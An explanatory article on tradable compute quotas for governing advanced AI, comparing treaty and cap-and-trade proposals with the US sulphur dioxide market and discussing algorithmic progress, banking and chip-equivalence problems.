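# Tradable compute quotas between states and firms

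## What is a tradable compute quota, and who has proposed one?

A tradable compute quota is a state's or firm's share of an agreed limit on computing power, which the holder may sell, lease or swap. Some researchers want governments to cap the computing power used for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), mostly because they fear what the largest systems might do. Regulators have for decades let holders of other capped resources trade their shares. Since 2005, for instance, power stations and factories in the European Union have bought and sold the right to emit carbon dioxide.

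Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. They measure it in chips, in the hours those chips work, or in the arithmetic operations the chips perform, usually floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that training a leading language model was approaching 10^27 FLOP at the start of 2026, and that a large model uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to answer a typical query. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia.

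AI development also needs data and algorithms, but anyone can copy them without leaving much trace. Chips are physical objects that few firms can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrow supply chain in which Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines required. The finished chips go into data centres that draw a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100 chips. There are also records of chip use because cloud companies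 already bill by the chip-hour, as Christoph points out in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026).

Compute is only a proxy for what a system can do, which is what worries people. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. They also cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that trend held, a fixed FLOP cap would, after two years, allow a system as capable as one that initially took nine times as much compute.

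### How cap-and-trade works

Suppose an authority sets a cap of 1,000 units for the year and issues 1,000 allowances, each granting the right to one unit. It can auction the allowances or give them away, and Bornstein and Bedi describe two common ways of giving them away. Under grandfathering, each firm's allocation is its past level multiplied by a reduction factor, *A* = γ*H*, where γ lies between 0 and 1; a firm with a history of 600 units and a γ of 0.9 receives 540. Under benchmarking, each firm's allocation is its current output multiplied by a standard for how much of the resource each unit of output should take. An efficient firm therefore receives more allowances than it needs, while a wasteful one has to buy more.

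Firms can then trade their allowances. Suppose a scheme has only two firms, X and Y, and each receives 500 allowances. X needs 420 and Y wants 580, so X sells 80 to Y. The registry, the official electronic record of who owns which allowances, moves 80 from X's account to Y's, and the total stays at 1,000.

Someone has to measure how much computing each firm does, so the unit needs a precise definition. Bornstein and Bedi give the H100 chip a top speed of 133.8 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format, while Scher and colleagues use 990 trillion for the same chip and format. Most likely, one figure counts the chip's general-purpose circuits and the other counts those built for multiplying matrices. If a rule didn't specify which to count, the amount of computing each quota allowed would be uncertain by a factor of about seven.

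At the end of the year, X surrenders 420 allowances and Y surrenders 580, matching their measured totals. If Y had bought only 50 allowances, it would be 30 short and would owe a penalty. Cheating is profitable whenever *pF* is less than *P*, where *p* is the probability that inspectors detect a shortfall, *F* is the fine for each missing allowance and *P* is the price of an allowance. If the chance of detection is one in five, the fine has to exceed five times the market price to make cheating unprofitable.

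Firms face such fines because governments can collect them. No comparable body can collect fines from a government that exceeds its own quota. For states, Scher and colleagues list measures ranging from diplomacy and economic sanctions to disrupting the offender's AI development, so the penalty is the least predictable part of any scheme between states.

### What an allowance permits, and who holds it

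An allowance can limit a stock or a flow. A holding allowance lets its owner possess or operate a chip, while a use allowance lets its owner perform a given amount of computation within a period. A holding quota also caps use, because each chip can perform only so much computation. At 990 trillion FLOP a second, one H100 running continuously for a year performs about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. A use quota lets a state keep any number of idle chips, so a state with a large idle stock could renounce the agreement and start a huge training run at once, a danger Scher and colleagues call breakout. Under a holding quota, the same state would first have to acquire the chips. Holding quotas are probably also easier to inspect, because inspectors can count chips on a visit, whereas measuring use takes meters or logs that run all year.

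States, firms or both could hold the allowances. If only states hold them, governments negotiate each trade and its price. If one government issues them to firms at home, the result resembles a domestic carbon market. In a mixed system, states receive national quotas and pass allowances to their firms, which then trade across borders. This is awkward because an ordinary commercial sale shifts part of one country's limit to another. A government that cares about its rivals' compute would presumably want a veto over such sales.

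Holders can sell, lease, swap or bank an allowance instead of using it. A sale transfers the allowance permanently, while a lease transfers it for a time. Leasing an allowance differs from renting chips from a cloud company, where the customer gets the machines' output and the allowance may stay with the operator. In a swap, two holders exchange allowances of different kinds or dates, such as some of this year's for some of next year's. Banking means saving unused allowances for a later period. This can be risky, because a state that banked a tenth of its use quota each year for five years could use an extra half-year's compute on a single project.

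### A lease across a border

Suppose state A has a holding quota of 1,000,000 allowances and state B has one of 800,000, with each allowance covering one H100-equivalent. A leases 50,000 allowances to a firm in B for one year, and the firm installs the chips in B. At least four records have to change when the lease begins and again when it ends.

| Record | When the lease starts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
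| State A's account in the registry | Falls to 950,000, with a return date | Returns to 1,000,000 |
| The firm's account in the registry | Rises by 50,000, marked with an expiry date | Falls by 50,000 |
| State B's national ceiling | Rises to 850,000 | Returns to 800,000 |
| Chip register (serial numbers, owners, sites) | Shows up to 50,000 more H100-equivalents in B | Shows those chips sold, moved, disabled or covered by other allowances |

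The two national ceilings must always add up to 1,800,000. If an official credits B and forgets to debit A, the total cap rises by 50,000 chips, even if no one smuggles any. The entries also depend on where the firm puts its machines. B's ceiling would not need to change if the machines were in A, and if they were in a third country, inspectors there would have to recognise allowances issued by A.

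The last row is the hardest to complete because chips work for several years but the lease lasts only one. When the lease expires, the firm still has chips it acquired lawfully but no longer has the right to hold them. Leasing allowances to use compute, rather than to hold chips, would avoid that problem but create another. Fifty thousand H100s running at full capacity for a year perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, more than Bornstein and Bedi's figure for training a leading model. That computation uses up the allowances, so the firm has none to return. State A has in effect sold a year's allowances, and the firm keeps any model it trained.

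### Caps without trade

The best-known drafts of an international compute cap include no quota accounts. Andrea Miotti, of the AI company Conjecture, published a model treaty three years before the trading proposals appeared. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states prohibit AI systems that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop, a limit called the Moratorium Threshold. Developers of systems between 10^21 FLOP, the Danger Threshold, and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards. States would report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, for which Miotti gives no number, and would meet every year to review the limit. In a companion paper, *Taking control*, he argues that such a cap would end the corporate race without affecting the vast majority of AI innovation.

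Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Their draft of November 2025 is far more detailed. It also bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues count 16-bit equivalents or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the site. Further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP would be illegal.

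Their hardware limit follows from those numbers. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. At a realistic pace, sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an owner who stayed within the limit could not easily break the ban in secret. The 10^24 FLOP threshold is about a thousandth of what the largest training runs now use.

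Miotti's treaty bans the "transfer" of AI systems above the threshold, and its preamble supports safeguarding the trade in powerful hardware, but none of its articles sets rules for moving chips between parties. Scher and colleagues would require a party to give a technical body 14 days' notice before moving chips from its declared clusters, at home or abroad. The body must approve the move and may send inspectors to watch. Sales between parties carry a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. The rules for chip-making equipment are stricter because a factory adds capacity for many years. Even a transfer between parties requires consensus on an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China.

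These are rules about hardware, and the draft's articles on training, chips and production assign no national quota that a party could sell. Tradable allowances need a limit on total compute. A ceiling on the size of each training run applies equally to everyone, and one developer's compliance leaves no spare room for another to buy. The draft comes closest to a tradable quota in a clause that lets the executive council restrict the world's annual production of AI chips. Scher and colleagues do not specify who would get the restricted output. Given the presumption of approval, it would presumably go to the highest bidders among the parties, creating a market in capped compute without initial quotas.

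### Proposals with trade

Three proposals from 2026 include trading. In January, Bornstein and Bedi proposed tradable allowances for firms that run AI models, under a cap that would not cover training. In February, Christoph proposed tradable permits for high-stakes training, with safer developers needing fewer. In both proposals, firms would do the trading.

The third comes closest to a market between states. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Thomas Larsen and five co-authors released in July, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, discuss its trading element, in which countries accept national caps on compute and robots, and companies trade permits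 freely. According to passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, production of both is allowed to grow fourfold a year, and the American cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents by 2032. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, put the limit at one doubling a year. Over four years the two rates produce a sixteenfold difference, so the size of the cap is less settled than the trading mechanism. Larsen and his co-authors would also consider cap-and-trade for consumer chips if production of those chips were heading for about twice its current level, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

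The reviewer on LessWrong largely endorses the plan but expects dividing the robot caps to be the hardest part to negotiate. Equal limits per person would cut into China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to limits based on existing numbers. For compute, the positions would probably reverse. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), so the United States would benefit from quotas based on existing holdings, and China from quotas based on population. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the people who proposed the plan see a 5 to 20 percent chance of something like it happening.

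As of December 2026, no government is known to have adopted or formally proposed a tradable compute scheme. Existing proposals come from academics, think tanks and independent researchers. The nearest official measure was the US caps on chip exports to most countries, announced in January 2025 and since rescinded.

### The political position in late 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Pacing could rely on incentives instead of a cap. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes thresholds for automated AI research, beyond which companies would have incentives to shift compute to other work, such as serving users. President Trump said the same month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. His administration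 had already persuaded the G20 countries to endorse the non-binding Carolina Principles, which advise against new regulatory bodies for AI, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). A registry of compute allowances would be hard to run without such a body. Talks with China went further on weapons than on compute. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports no agreed limit on either side's compute, and Bessent presented the understanding as separate from the two countries' competition. Four days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres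 that Chinese customers rent.

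## What would trading add to a cap?

Trading lets holders change their shares of a cap without changing the total. The argument for allowing it starts from how much one more unit is worth to each holder.

Firms X and Y again have 500 allowances each under a cap of 1,000. Each firm does its most profitable computing first, so every further unit is worth a little less than the last. Suppose the next unit is worth $94 to X, minus ten cents for every unit X already uses. Y has more customers, so the next unit is worth $110 to Y, minus ten cents for every unit Y already uses. At 500 units each, another unit is worth $44 to X and $60 to Y, so both gain if X sells Y an allowance at any price in between. As more allowances are sold, X gives up more valuable work and Y adds less valuable work. When X has 420 and Y has 580, the next unit is worth $52 to both, and another sale would bring no gain. The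 work X dropped was worth $3,840 and the work Y added is worth $4,480, so the same 1,000 units now earn $640 more.

A firm's marginal value is what one more unit of quota is worth to it. In a larger market with a common price, each firm buys quota while its marginal value is above the price and sells while it is below, so all firms end up with the same marginal value.

A regulator could have assigned quotas of 420 and 580 from the start, but only by knowing both firms' business plans, and each firm would have good reason to exaggerate its needs. With trading, the regulator only has to choose the total.

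### The theory, and who gets the allowances

In *Pollution, Property and Prices*, Dales (1968) proposed such a market for water pollution. A government would set the total waste allowed into each waterway, and firms would buy and sell the right to discharge it. Berta (2020) recounts in *Efficiency Without Optimality* that Dales left the total to politicians because he doubted that economists could help much in choosing it. Such a market lets firms meet a cap at the lowest cost, even if the cap is far too high or too low.

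Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, showed that with enough traders, firms reach a pollution target at the lowest total cost, whoever received the licences first. The economist Kenneth Arrow's work had shown that if each polluter had to bargain separately with each victim, every market would have one buyer and one seller, and nothing would push them towards a competitive price. Licences that many firms can hold avoid this problem, but it would return in a compute market with only the United States and China.

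In the example, suppose X starts with 800 allowances and Y with 200. X sells 380 to Y, and they finish with 420 and 580, as before. If Y starts with the 800 instead, it sells 220 to X and they finish with the same amounts. The starting split changes which firm gets richer, since the 600 extra allowances are worth $31,200 at $52 each. Politicians can therefore use free allowances to win over opponents without raising the cost of the scheme. If the same held for compute, the dispute over whether to divide quotas by population or by existing chips would be about money, because the computing would end up in the same places either way.

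The conditions are fairly demanding. *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (Hahn and Stavins 2010) examines them. Transaction costs are the easiest obstacle to see. Suppose lawyers and inspectors cost $10 for every allowance traded. If X and Y start with 500 each, they now stop trading at 470 and 530, because the remaining gain no longer covers the fee. If X starts with 200 and Y with 800, they stop at 370 and 630, so the change in initial shares moves 100 units of computing from X to Y. The fee could be large for sales across a border, because governments may want to approve each one.

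The result can also fail if a dominant trader can move the price, or if a young firm can't borrow enough to buy allowances that it would use well. It fails if managers don't try to minimise costs, or if a firm can enlarge its future allocation by using more now. Montgomery found an exception for pollution that does more harm in some places than in others. If a licence covers a ton emitted anywhere, only certain initial allocations guarantee the cheapest outcome, and sometimes none does.

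### What trading saved in the sulphur dioxide market

The American market in sulphur dioxide, the gas from coal-fired power stations that causes acid rain, is a well-studied test of trading under a cap. Congress created it in 1990. The 110 dirtiest plants joined in 1995 and nearly all other fossil-fuel plants in 2000, under a cap of 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. The plants received their allowances free, according to how much fuel they had burned in the mid-1980s, and could save unused ones for later years. Monitors measured emissions continuously, and owners paid $2,000 for each ton they emitted without an allowance. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that compliance was nearly 100 percent.

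Estimates of the savings from sulphur dioxide trading range from 15 to 90 percent of what conventional regulation would have cost. They vary this much because researchers compare trading with different rules. A government might force every plant to install scrubbers, which strip sulphur from the exhaust, or it might set one emission rate for all plants and let each choose how to meet it. Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, forecast the savings relative to both. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, used what 761 generating units actually did in 2002 to estimate the savings.

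| Estimate | Period | Alternative rule | Yearly saving (1995 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and colleagues, forecast | 1995–1999 | One emission rate for all | $250 million |
| Carlson and colleagues, forecast | 2010 | One emission rate for all | $784 million |
| Carlson and colleagues, forecast | 2010 | Compulsory scrubbers | Almost $1.6 billion |
| Chan and colleagues, after the event | 2002 | One emission rate for all | About $200 million |

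The later figure is about a quarter of the matching forecast for 2010. Part of the gap comes from how Chan and colleagues measured the savings. The units in their study emitted 40 percent more than their allowances for the year studied, and covered the difference with allowances they had bought or banked. The researchers therefore compared trading with an equally lenient uniform rule, which left less for trading to save. They also left out the value of banking and call their figure a lower bound. The rest of the gap comes from a wrong assumption in the forecast. Carlson and colleagues expected older plants to build no more scrubbers after 1995, but the number of these units with scrubbers had grown by half by 2002.

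Trading also started badly. Power companies spent $280 million more in 1995 and $339 million more in 1996 than the cheapest way of making the same cuts would have cost, which probably wiped out the gain from trading in those years. Some state regulators had encouraged scrubbers to protect jobs in high-sulphur coal mines, and many made companies wait to recover the cost of allowances they bought, so managers in those companies had little reason to look for the cheapest option.

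Officials nevertheless credited trading with a much larger fall in costs, most of which had other causes. In 1997 Carol Browner, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, pointed out that industry had predicted a price of $1,500 per allowance and that allowances were selling for less than $100. The agency itself had expected the programme to cost between $2.3 billion and $6.2 billion a year, while Carlson and colleagues estimated $1.04 billion. One cause was that low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana had become cheaper to transport after Congress freed the railways to set their own rates. Engineers had also learned to burn this coal in old boilers, and emissions had fallen before the programme began, so plants had less left to cut.

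When Carlson and colleagues reran their model with 1989 coal prices and technology, the cost with trading rose from $1.04 billion to $1.90 billion, and the cost of a uniform emission rate rose by nearly the same amount, from $1.82 billion to $2.67 billion. Cheap coal and better engineering would have saved about $0.9 billion a year under either rule, and trading saved another amount a little under $0.8 billion. If a compute market opened while chips were getting cheaper, its supporters could easily make Browner's mistake and credit trading with savings that came from falling prices.

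Even the forecast saving from trading is small compared with the cap's benefits. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion in yearly benefits, nearly all from people breathing fewer fine particles. A uniform rule with the same total emissions would have delivered most of that. Trading may have mattered more for getting a cap through Congress. Members had introduced over 70 bills on these emissions during the 1980s, and the drafters of the 1990 law could offer free allowances in return for support.

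### Bornstein and Bedi's allowances for AI

The most fully worked-out version for AI comes from Bornstein and Bedi, who want to cut emissions and help smaller developers compete. They aren't trying to slow the development of dangerous systems. Under their version of benchmarking, each firm receives

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*

allowances. *O* is the firm's output, which they define as the number of FLOP it performs. *B* is the benchmark, the electrical power that a FLOP ought to take. *C* is an adjustment, normally 1, which the authority can raise for a firm that runs on clean energy or lower for one that broke the rules the year before. The allowances are therefore in units of power, and the computing they permit depends on the firm's own efficiency. If *E* is the power it actually uses per FLOP, it may perform *F* = *A*/*E*. With an output of 100, a benchmark of 1 and no adjustment, a firm gets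 100 allowances. If its chips need only 0.8 units of power per FLOP, it can perform 125 units of computing, or perform 100 and sell the 20 allowances left over.

Bornstein and Bedi leave training out of the cap because they think limiting development would be harsh, unrealistic and damaging to research. Inference, the computing a finished model does to answer its users, brings in most of the revenue and, according to the studies they cite, produces an outsized share of emissions. But a firm short of allowances could move chips from serving customers to training its next model. This cap would do nothing for people who want a cap because of what the largest training runs might produce, and it might even make those runs larger.

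They then try to prove that trading reduces computing. In their model a firm that performs *x* FLOP suffers a loss of 1/*x*^*k* from the imperfections of its AI, so more computing helps but helps less each time. It also pays *a* for each FLOP. It does best when the benefit of one more FLOP equals its cost, which gives

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)).

Now let the firm buy or sell allowances at a price *b* per FLOP. Each FLOP it performs costs *a* in electricity and equipment, and also uses up an allowance it could have sold for *b*. The full cost is *a* + *b*, and the best choice becomes

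*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

With *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, computing falls from 10 units to 7.07. As in Montgomery's result, the firm's allocation *F* doesn't appear in the formula, so a firm allocated 9 units and a firm allocated 5 both perform 7.07 units of computing, after the first sells 1.93 and the second buys 2.07.

The algebra is right, but it treats the allowance price as fixed, when in a real market the price depends on how scarce allowances are. Suppose all firms are identical and each receives 9 units. At a price of 0.01, each wants to use 7.07 units and sell the rest, so there are no buyers. The price must fall until each firm wants to use all 9, which happens when 1/(0.01 + *b*) = 81, or *b* is about 0.0023. No one trades, and each firm's computing falls from 10 to 9 because of the cap. If each firm received 11 units, allowances would be worthless and computing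 would stay at 10.

The same flaw affects their claim that the scheme can leave firms better off. At the assumed price, a firm that receives 10 units gains because it sells 2.93 of them. But it would have used 10 units without the scheme, so if every firm were like it, none would buy and the price would be zero.

Firms trade quota when they differ, for example in their computing costs. If a second firm has computing costs of 0.02, twice the first firm's, and the two start with equal shares of a 15-unit cap, the quota price settles at about 0.0038. The second firm sells roughly one unit to the first, which leaves the second with about 6.5 units and the first with about 8.5. Here too, the cap reduces total compute, and trade moves some of what remains to the firm that can use it more cheaply.

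### Is the total capped at all?

The proof treats *F* as fixed, but under the allocation rule it grows with the firm's own computing. If a firm is efficient enough to receive allowances for 90 percent of its computing, each extra FLOP uses one allowance and brings in 0.9 of another, so the firm pays only a tenth of the market price of an allowance. With the same numbers as before, its computing falls from 10 to 9.53 instead of 7.07. A firm that exactly meets the benchmark receives a full allowance for every FLOP, so it has no reason to cut back.

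The same is true of the industry as a whole. With every adjustment set at 1, the authority issues *B* allowances for each FLOP that firms perform, and firms need enough allowances to cover the power they use. They can all comply as long as their average power per FLOP is no higher than *B*. If every firm doubled its computing, the supply of allowances would double too. This is a tradable efficiency standard. It could be a sensible way to save electricity, but it doesn't cap total compute. Bornstein and Bedi make the same criticism of credit programmes, in which firms earn credits for beating a baseline but total emissions can keep rising.

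They expect the total to fall because the benchmark will tighten as firms improve. But if the benchmark and firms' power use per unit of computing both drop by a tenth, the permitted computing stays the same. Basing allowances on past computing would help more, because it would limit the current year's total. They mention that the EU bases allocations on a two-year average of output. The total could still grow at about the rate by which efficiency gains exceeded the tightening of the benchmark, and firms would still have a reason to compute more now to receive more allowances later. To cap compute, an authority has to fix the number of allowances before dividing them.

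### Most valued by whom?

In the example of X and Y, a unit's value was the profit it brought the firm. A market ranks uses only by what bidders will pay, which depends on how much money they have as well as on what the computing is for. A company that uses AI to place advertisements could outbid a university studying a rare disease, and by the market's measure the allowance would have gone to its most valued use.

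The sulphur dioxide market treated a ton emitted in Wyoming the same as a ton emitted near Philadelphia. Sellers were more often in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi, and buyers in the crowded Midwest and East. Chan and colleagues estimate that damage to health in 2002 was $2.1 billion, or 1.8 percent, higher than if every plant had kept to its own allowances. They warn against comparing that figure with the $200 million saving, because the two cover different groups of plants. Trading did slightly less harm than a uniform emission rate would have. Still, each sale made sense to the buyer and the seller, and the people downwind had no say in it. The harm from trading compute quotas may also depend on who buys them.

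Bornstein and Bedi hope that academics and small companies will benefit by selling allowances they don't need. Only firms that use more than a set amount of computing would receive allowances, though, so a university laboratory or a very small company would probably have none to sell. A somewhat larger start-up could sell its surplus to stay in business, but the right to do the computing would go to the highest bidder, quite possibly one of the large companies it was trying to compete with.

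## How does a unit of compute differ from a tonne of carbon dioxide?

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere. A carbon regulator can therefore let any firm buy an allowance from any other. Compute may be more like sulphur dioxide, whose harm depends on which plant emits it, because much of the danger people worry about comes from how much compute one developer uses in a single training run.

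If a hundred firms each hold allowances for 10^25 FLOP, none of them can train a model on the scale of the leading ones, which take nearly 10^27. If one firm buys all the allowances, it can, though the total in the registry stays the same. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, describe performance as rising with training compute, "with occasional surprising leaps". If dangerous abilities arrive in such leaps, one large run could produce them when a hundred small runs would not. Other harms, such as automated fraud, probably grow with the total compute used for them, so for those it matters less who holds the allowances.

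### Hot spots and trading ratios

Trading can concentrate pollution in one place, which economists call a hot spot. One remedy is a trading ratio, which requires more allowances per tonne where pollution does more harm. Suppose a tonne of soot does $2,000 of damage near a city and $1,000 in open country. With a ratio of two to one, a city plant has to buy 20 allowances from a rural plant to emit ten more tonnes. Damage rises by $20,000 in the city and falls by $20,000 in the country, so total harm is unchanged.

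Ratios suit soot because a plant stays where it is, so scientists can use wind and population data to estimate the damage before anyone trades. The buyer of a compute allowance may use it to answer customers' questions or add it to a huge training run, and may not have decided which. The authority would therefore have to apply the ratio later, when the firm surrenders allowances for what it did. It might ask for one allowance per unit for the first four units of any run, and two per unit after that. A ten-unit run would then require 16 allowances, while two five-unit runs would need 12 in total. Developers would have a reason to train smaller models, but also to pass off one large run as two small ones.

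A simpler design would let firms trade allowances for total compute, but set a separate limit on each run that they couldn't raise by buying more. The essay Keep the Future Human proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network, along with a rate limit. Under such a cap, a large developer could buy allowances to train more models or serve more customers, but not to train a model that exceeds the cap. Some of the gains from trade would be lost, because the developers who want the biggest runs would probably pay the most for allowances.

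### A FLOP goes further each year

A tonne of carbon dioxide will trap as much heat in 2030 as it does now, even if better technology lets a factory make more steel per tonne emitted. But better software lets a developer train a more capable model with the same number of FLOP, so if the worry is capability, each compute allowance permits more harm every year. Limits on fishing days became less effective in much the same way when owners bought better boats.

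The compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance falls over time. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data. The best-known estimate, from 2024, covers 231 language models. It found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). This is close to the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite. Most later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and found a sixfold fall each year.

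The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a trend line for each of a series of capability levels, using the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell sixteenfold a year on the median line and sixtyfold on a weighted average, and the author expects a fall of about twentyfold in the coming year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, gives a best guess of tenfold a year.

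| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | How far a fixed cap loosens in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | 20 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 216 times |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1,000 times |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 8,000 times |

To hold capabilities level, the authority would have to shrink the cap as fast as software improved. Suppose the cap starts at 1,000 units. If software improves threefold a year, the cap has to fall to 333 units after one year, 111 after two and 37 after three. If it improves tenfold a year, the cap has to fall to 100, then 10, then 1. An authority that expected threefold progress and got tenfold would have a 37-unit cap in the third year that allowed as much as 37,000 units did at the start. If it expected tenfold and got threefold, its one-unit cap would allow only as much as 27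 units did at the start, and it would have shut down most of the industry unnecessarily. Anyone who bought a permanent allowance would also want to know how fast it would shrink, so contracts would probably have to transfer a percentage of the cap instead of a number of units.

The ranges are wide because developers seldom publish how much compute they used, and because benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Epoch AI describes one case in which OpenAI's GPT-5 matched Grok 4, a rival model released about a month earlier, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, compute efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year. The author acknowledges that one of the estimates from earlier work could be up to nine times too fast.

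A cap might itself slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. The paper estimates that for small training runs, all the new methods from 2012 to 2023 together cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 100, compared with the factor of 22,000 that the 2024 study implied. Developers limited to small runs by a cap would therefore gain less from new methods. Selling allowances to the largest developers could have the opposite effect, because they would get more capability from the same number of allowances.

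That is encouraging for supporters of a cap, but Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that used at most about 10^18. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that software improved during years when compute was also growing fast, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well.

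### Saving compute for later

A chip that sits idle for a week loses that week's computing for good, whereas a power station that closes for a week can burn its coal later. A firm that banks a use allowance therefore saves the right to compute but no machine time. Suppose a state's chips can perform 1,000 units a year and its use quota is 900. If it uses 800 in one year and banks 100, it may perform 1,000 the next year. That is all its chips can do, so it could not use any further savings until it bought more chips. A limit on hardware would therefore reduce the danger of a state saving up allowances for one enormous run.

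Holding allowances apply at every moment, so a state with 1,000 allowances and 900 chips has saved nothing it could use later. If the rules let it carry the unused 100 forward, it could own 1,100 chips the next year but would have to get rid of 100 the year after, even though they had years of life left. An authority would probably forbid this kind of banking.

Carbon regulators can be fairly free in letting firms bank allowances (save them for later years) because the year in which a tonne is emitted makes little difference to the climate. The date matters more for compute because software improves. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, a firm that saves an allowance for three years can do 27 times as much with it as when it was issued. The authority could correct for this by cutting saved allowances to a third each year, so that 90 became 30 and then 10. Few firms would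 then save, and prices could swing at the end of each period because a surplus would be nearly worthless and a firm that was short would have no reserve to draw on.

### Which chips count as one chip

The world's AI chips add up to more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The usual conversion compares how many operations each chip can perform per second and ignores many other differences between chips.

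Nvidia's H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and it moves data in and out of that memory 43 percent faster. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) combines five such specifications and scores the H200 at 1.26 and the H100 at 1.00. An allowance system that counted only operations would count the two chips equally.

The H20, a slowed-down H200 that Nvidia sold in China, shows how large the error can get when chips are counted by rated speed. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power. The H100 has the same rated speed as the H200, so an H20 counts as less than a sixth of an H100. Yet the H20 is about 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) made much the same point before the chip went into mass production.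 A firm with 6,000 holding allowances could own 6,000 H100s or about 36,000 H20s, and the H20s would serve customers as fast as about 43,000 H100s. The H20s would cost more and take up more space than the 6,000 H100s, but firms would buy them if allowances were scarcer than money.

A chip running a language model often spends its time waiting for data, so its rated computing speed doesn't fully measure how much work it can do. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls counting operations "only half the story", because memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processing units, matters too. Ratings can overstate or understate gains in useful capacity. From Nvidia's A100 to its B200, peak computing speed rose about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language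 Models* (2026), so on work that depends on memory, a B200 is worth fewer A100s than its rating suggests. For the world's chips as a whole, though, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while rated compute grew 2.6 times.

What a unit of compute can do also depends on how the chips are connected. Developers usually train large models across thousands of chips with very fast connections, while far fewer chips can run a finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to use this difference to slow training. Chips would have fast connections within small groups but only slow ones between groups, so that a large training run takes, say, a hundred times as long. Two states could then have equal numbers of identical chips but very different abilities to train large models.

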